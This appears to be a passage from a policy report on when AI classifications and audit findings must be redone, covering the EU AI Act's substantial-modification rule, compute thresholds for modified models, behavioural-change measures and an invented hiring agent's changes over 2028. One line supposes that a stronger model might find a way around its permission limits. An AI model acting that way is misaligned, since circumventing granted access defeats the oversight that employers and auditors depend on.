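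Separate schemes can also cover systems that others miss. The developer's capability threshold can cover the internal model, which product law may not reach, and EU law covers the CV-ranking tool, which a capability threshold would not cover. If three schemes each missed 20% of dangerous systems, and their misses were independent, less than 1% of dangerous systems would be missed by all three.

The biology model falls outside several schemes for related reasons, since it is small, narrow and not intended for a regulated use. The schemes assign different grades because they have different purposes, but that doesn't justify leaving a dangerous system outside all of them or letting the vendor of a CV-ranking tool check its own work. Legislators could correct both problems without merging the scales, by adding a threshold for dangerous biological ability and requiring outside assessment for more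 of the uses already on the high-risk list.

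## When a classification or an audit finding must be redone

The grades in the five cases describe each system at one moment. The acne app moves from A3 to A4 after its 100th patient, and the other systems could change just as suddenly. Anyone relying on last year's classification needs to know which grades still hold and whether the auditor's conclusions still apply to the system now in use.

### How the grades go out of date

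| Grade | What changes it | How quickly | Who probably knows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | A new model version, or a better way to draw out what the old one can do | Often within months | The developer or vendor |
| Autonomy level | A new tool, a wider permission or a removed approval step | In an afternoon | The customer's administrators |
| Risk tier | A new use, a new group of users or an amended law | Rarely, but sometimes with no technical change | The staff who use the system |
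| Assurance finding | Any of these changes, if the conclusion depended on it | As fast as its least stable assumption | Possibly nobody |

A capability grade can change while the model stays the same. If evaluators find a better way to prompt a model, or let it compute for longer, the model may pass a test it failed before. The earlier grade was then too low, and any finding that relied on it needs rechecking.

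Autonomy can change while capability stays the same, as it would if ExxonMobil moved its data-repair system from A2 to A3. The audit findings may still need to be reviewed again, because evidence about an agent that only advises is of little use in assessing one that acts.

An audit finding can lapse even when nobody has changed the system it covers. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system on data from newer patients, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly people. But the second vendor tested its alarms with the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well. An auditor of the alarm system should therefore list the version of the scoring system among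 the finding's assumptions.

### Findings with validity conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. It should also define which changes are material. After a material change, the certification loses its full status until an auditor has reviewed it. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

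They match the timing of reviews to how fast things change:

- **Periodic deep review**, perhaps once or twice a year, covers slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and security.
- **Review triggered by events** follows a training run, a release or a serious incident.
- **Automated monitoring** covers the model's behaviour, its configuration and the way people use it.

For the hiring assistant, an assessor might check once a year that recruiters have the authority to overrule it, and retest fairness after every model update. Software could alert the employer whenever someone changes a permission.

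Periodic review alone would be too slow. If an unreported change is equally likely at any time of year, a yearly review finds it six months later on average. Monitoring could find a changed permission within minutes, but it can't show whether recruiters feel free to challenge a ranking.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should trigger recertification. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by tying the trigger to the claim being audited. For the fairness claim, the vendor could run every new version on the same set of past applications. If the share of disabled candidates it shortlists changed by more than one percentage point, the finding would lapse, regardless of how much the model had changed in other ways.

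### Changes to a high-risk system

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A substantial modification is a change after sale or first use that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

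A reassessment after a modification can cover less than the first assessment. CERRE cites EU product guidance under which a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

One of CERRE's examples concerns a retailer with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is harder to say whether any of the following would be enough by itself:

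- using the tool for all the retailer's jobs
- retraining it on the latest year's applications
- lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings
- replacing the underlying model with a newer version

Whether a classification or an audit finding must be redone depends partly on what the vendor foresaw, so a vendor can reduce later work by describing many possible changes in its first assessment. But foreseeing an update does not show that it will be safe. A vendor that writes "we will upgrade the model" has not shown that the next model will rank fairly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour. An assessor should ask for the limits that each new version must meet and for the test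 results.

CERRE warns that a very broad reading of "substantial" would discourage companies from improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow reading. However, CERRE also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. This check is needed because ten updates that each cut the share of disabled candidates on the shortlist by 0.8 percentage points would each stay within a one-point limit, yet together they would cut it by eight points. The vendor should therefore compare each version with both the previous one and the one it originally assessed.

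There is little practice to learn from yet, because the rules for listed uses do not start until December 2027. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidance on substantial modification.

### Changes to a general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the one-third threshold is indicative.

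Suppose the hiring assistant's vendor fine-tunes the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of job applications takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or one ten-thousandth of the original compute. The vendor would remain far below the threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ operations even if the fine-tuning made the rankings much less fair.

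A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. In this example, that is a sixtieth of the true threshold, so a developer's secrecy could bring a modifier under the rules.

The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing the risks throughout that lifecycle, whether or not an update creates a "new" model.

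The Code of Practice exempts similarly safe models from outside evaluation, but the developer has to show that a new model qualifies. A high-risk system, by contrast, keeps its existing assessment unless a change counts as a substantial modification. The Code's approach is better suited to updates whose effects are unknown.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. The Commission announced the study in October 2025 as part of a series that had informed its guidelines (European Commission, 2025).

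One of Pacchiardi and colleagues' measures compares capability profiles. Evaluators score each model on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the differences between the old model and the new one. If the old model scores 3 on all four and the new one scores 3.5 on all four, the total difference is 2. A new model that scores 5 on one ability and 3 on the rest also differs by 2. The largest single difference is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the total because successive changes in the same direction add up, which helps with gradual drift. An auditor worried about one dangerous ability would do better to look at the largest difference.

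The other measure compares individual answers and allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5 (0.09 ÷ 0.18). They give different answers to the other 9% of questions even though they are equally accurate.

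Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability profiles are better for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new. For the hiring assistant, individual answers are probably more informative, since a replacement model could be just as accurate overall but reject different people. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure because they regard that as a policy decision.

### Which tests notice a change in autonomy

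Suppose the employer lets the hiring assistant send rejections without approval and changes nothing else.

| Test | What it examines | Would it notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification | A high-risk system | Possibly, if the vendor had not planned for the change |
| One-third compute test | Further training by another company | No |
| Code of Practice exception | A developer's new model | No, because the employer made the change |
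| Behavioural test | A model's abilities or answers | No |
| Validity conditions | Whatever the auditor named | Yes, if they include the approval step |

The behavioural test would miss the change because the model still gives the same answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues count adding tools, or software that organises a model's work into steps, as a change that does not directly modify the model.

Substantial modification is the only legal test here that might cover a change in human oversight, because oversight is one of the high-risk requirements. CERRE lists changes to oversight arrangements among the possible triggers. But the test does not cover systems outside the high-risk tier, such as the agent that runs an online shop's servers at night. It is also hard to apply when recruiters gradually stop reading what they approve, because nobody has modified anything on a particular day. A validity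 condition could cover this case by requiring recruiters to keep finding at least 80% of planted errors.

### One agent from January to July

In an invented example, a vendor sells an agent that schedules job interviews. In January 2028, the agent suggests times and a recruiter sends the invitations. It is exempt from the high-risk tier because it is a scheduling tool.

| Month | Change | Capability | Autonomy | Risk tier |
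|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None; an auditor examines the agent | C3 | A2 | Exempt |
| March | It gains an email tool and sends invitations, while recruiters watch and can cancel | C3 | A3 | Exempt |
| May | The vendor installs a stronger model | C4 | A3 | Exempt |
| July | The employer also uses it to rank applicants | C4 | A3 for booking, A2 for ranking | High-risk |

The auditor reached four conclusions in January. The next table assumes that the auditor renews or replaces each lapsed finding before the next change.

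| January conclusion | March: new tool | May: new model | July: new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested times suit both calendars | Survives | Lapses | Survives |
| Only a recruiter can send an invitation | Now false; needs replacing | Replacement survives | Replacement survives |
| The agent can reach only the calendar | Now false; needs new limits and tests | Needs retesting | Needs new limits and tests |
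| The vendor tests each version before release | Survives | Survives | Survives, for scheduling only |

In March, the auditor replaces the second conclusion with a finding that the agent can invite only people whom a recruiter has selected. A small conventional program enforces this by checking each address against the recruiter's list. The new finding still holds after the model changes in May because the program works the same way whichever model writes the email. The third conclusion is less certain. The permissions are the same in May as in April, but a more capable model might find a way around them.

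The employer changes the intended purpose in July, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs a conformity assessment. The vendor must help with this unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn the agent into a high-risk system. The January conclusions do not cover the fairness of rankings, so the auditor needs a new claim and new evidence.

Redoing all four conclusions after each change would take 12 checks. With named conditions, the auditor does five, plus the work on fairness.

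The July change is also the easiest to miss, because recruiters could start pasting CVs into the agent without anyone changing a setting, while the email tool and the new model are recorded in the software. CERRE considers it unclear when such everyday use turns a general-purpose assistant into a high-risk system.

### The cost of keeping up

Critics could object that no company can afford to reclassify its systems constantly. If a frontier developer released a major update every month and bought a new AAL-1 audit each time, it would pay $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year, based on loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues. That is comparable to the cost of AAL-3, for much weaker assurance. Frequent reviews can also become careless. Someone who has to regrade 50 systems every month will probably copy most of last month's answers, and old evidence will look current because it has a new date.

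Automation can remove much of this work. Suppose an employer makes 200 changes a year to its AI systems, and five of them affect an audit finding. A monitoring program flags 90% of those five and 5% of the rest. People would then review about 14 changes a year instead of 200. About once every two years, the program would miss a change that affects a finding, so the periodic review would still be useful.

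Limiting reviews to named assumptions saves money too, but it fails if nobody names the right assumption. The hospital's alarm system could pass every check on its version and settings even though the scores it receives have changed. Companies also have a reason to keep the list of assumptions short, so the auditor should write it. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against the opposite mistake of reacting to every minor change.

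The objection therefore applies strongly to repeating whole audits but much less to checking specific conditions. Even a small employer could keep a page with each finding, listing the model version, the agent's permissions, the approved uses and the date its recruiters were last tested. It would need to call the assessor only when an entry changed or a test was overdue.
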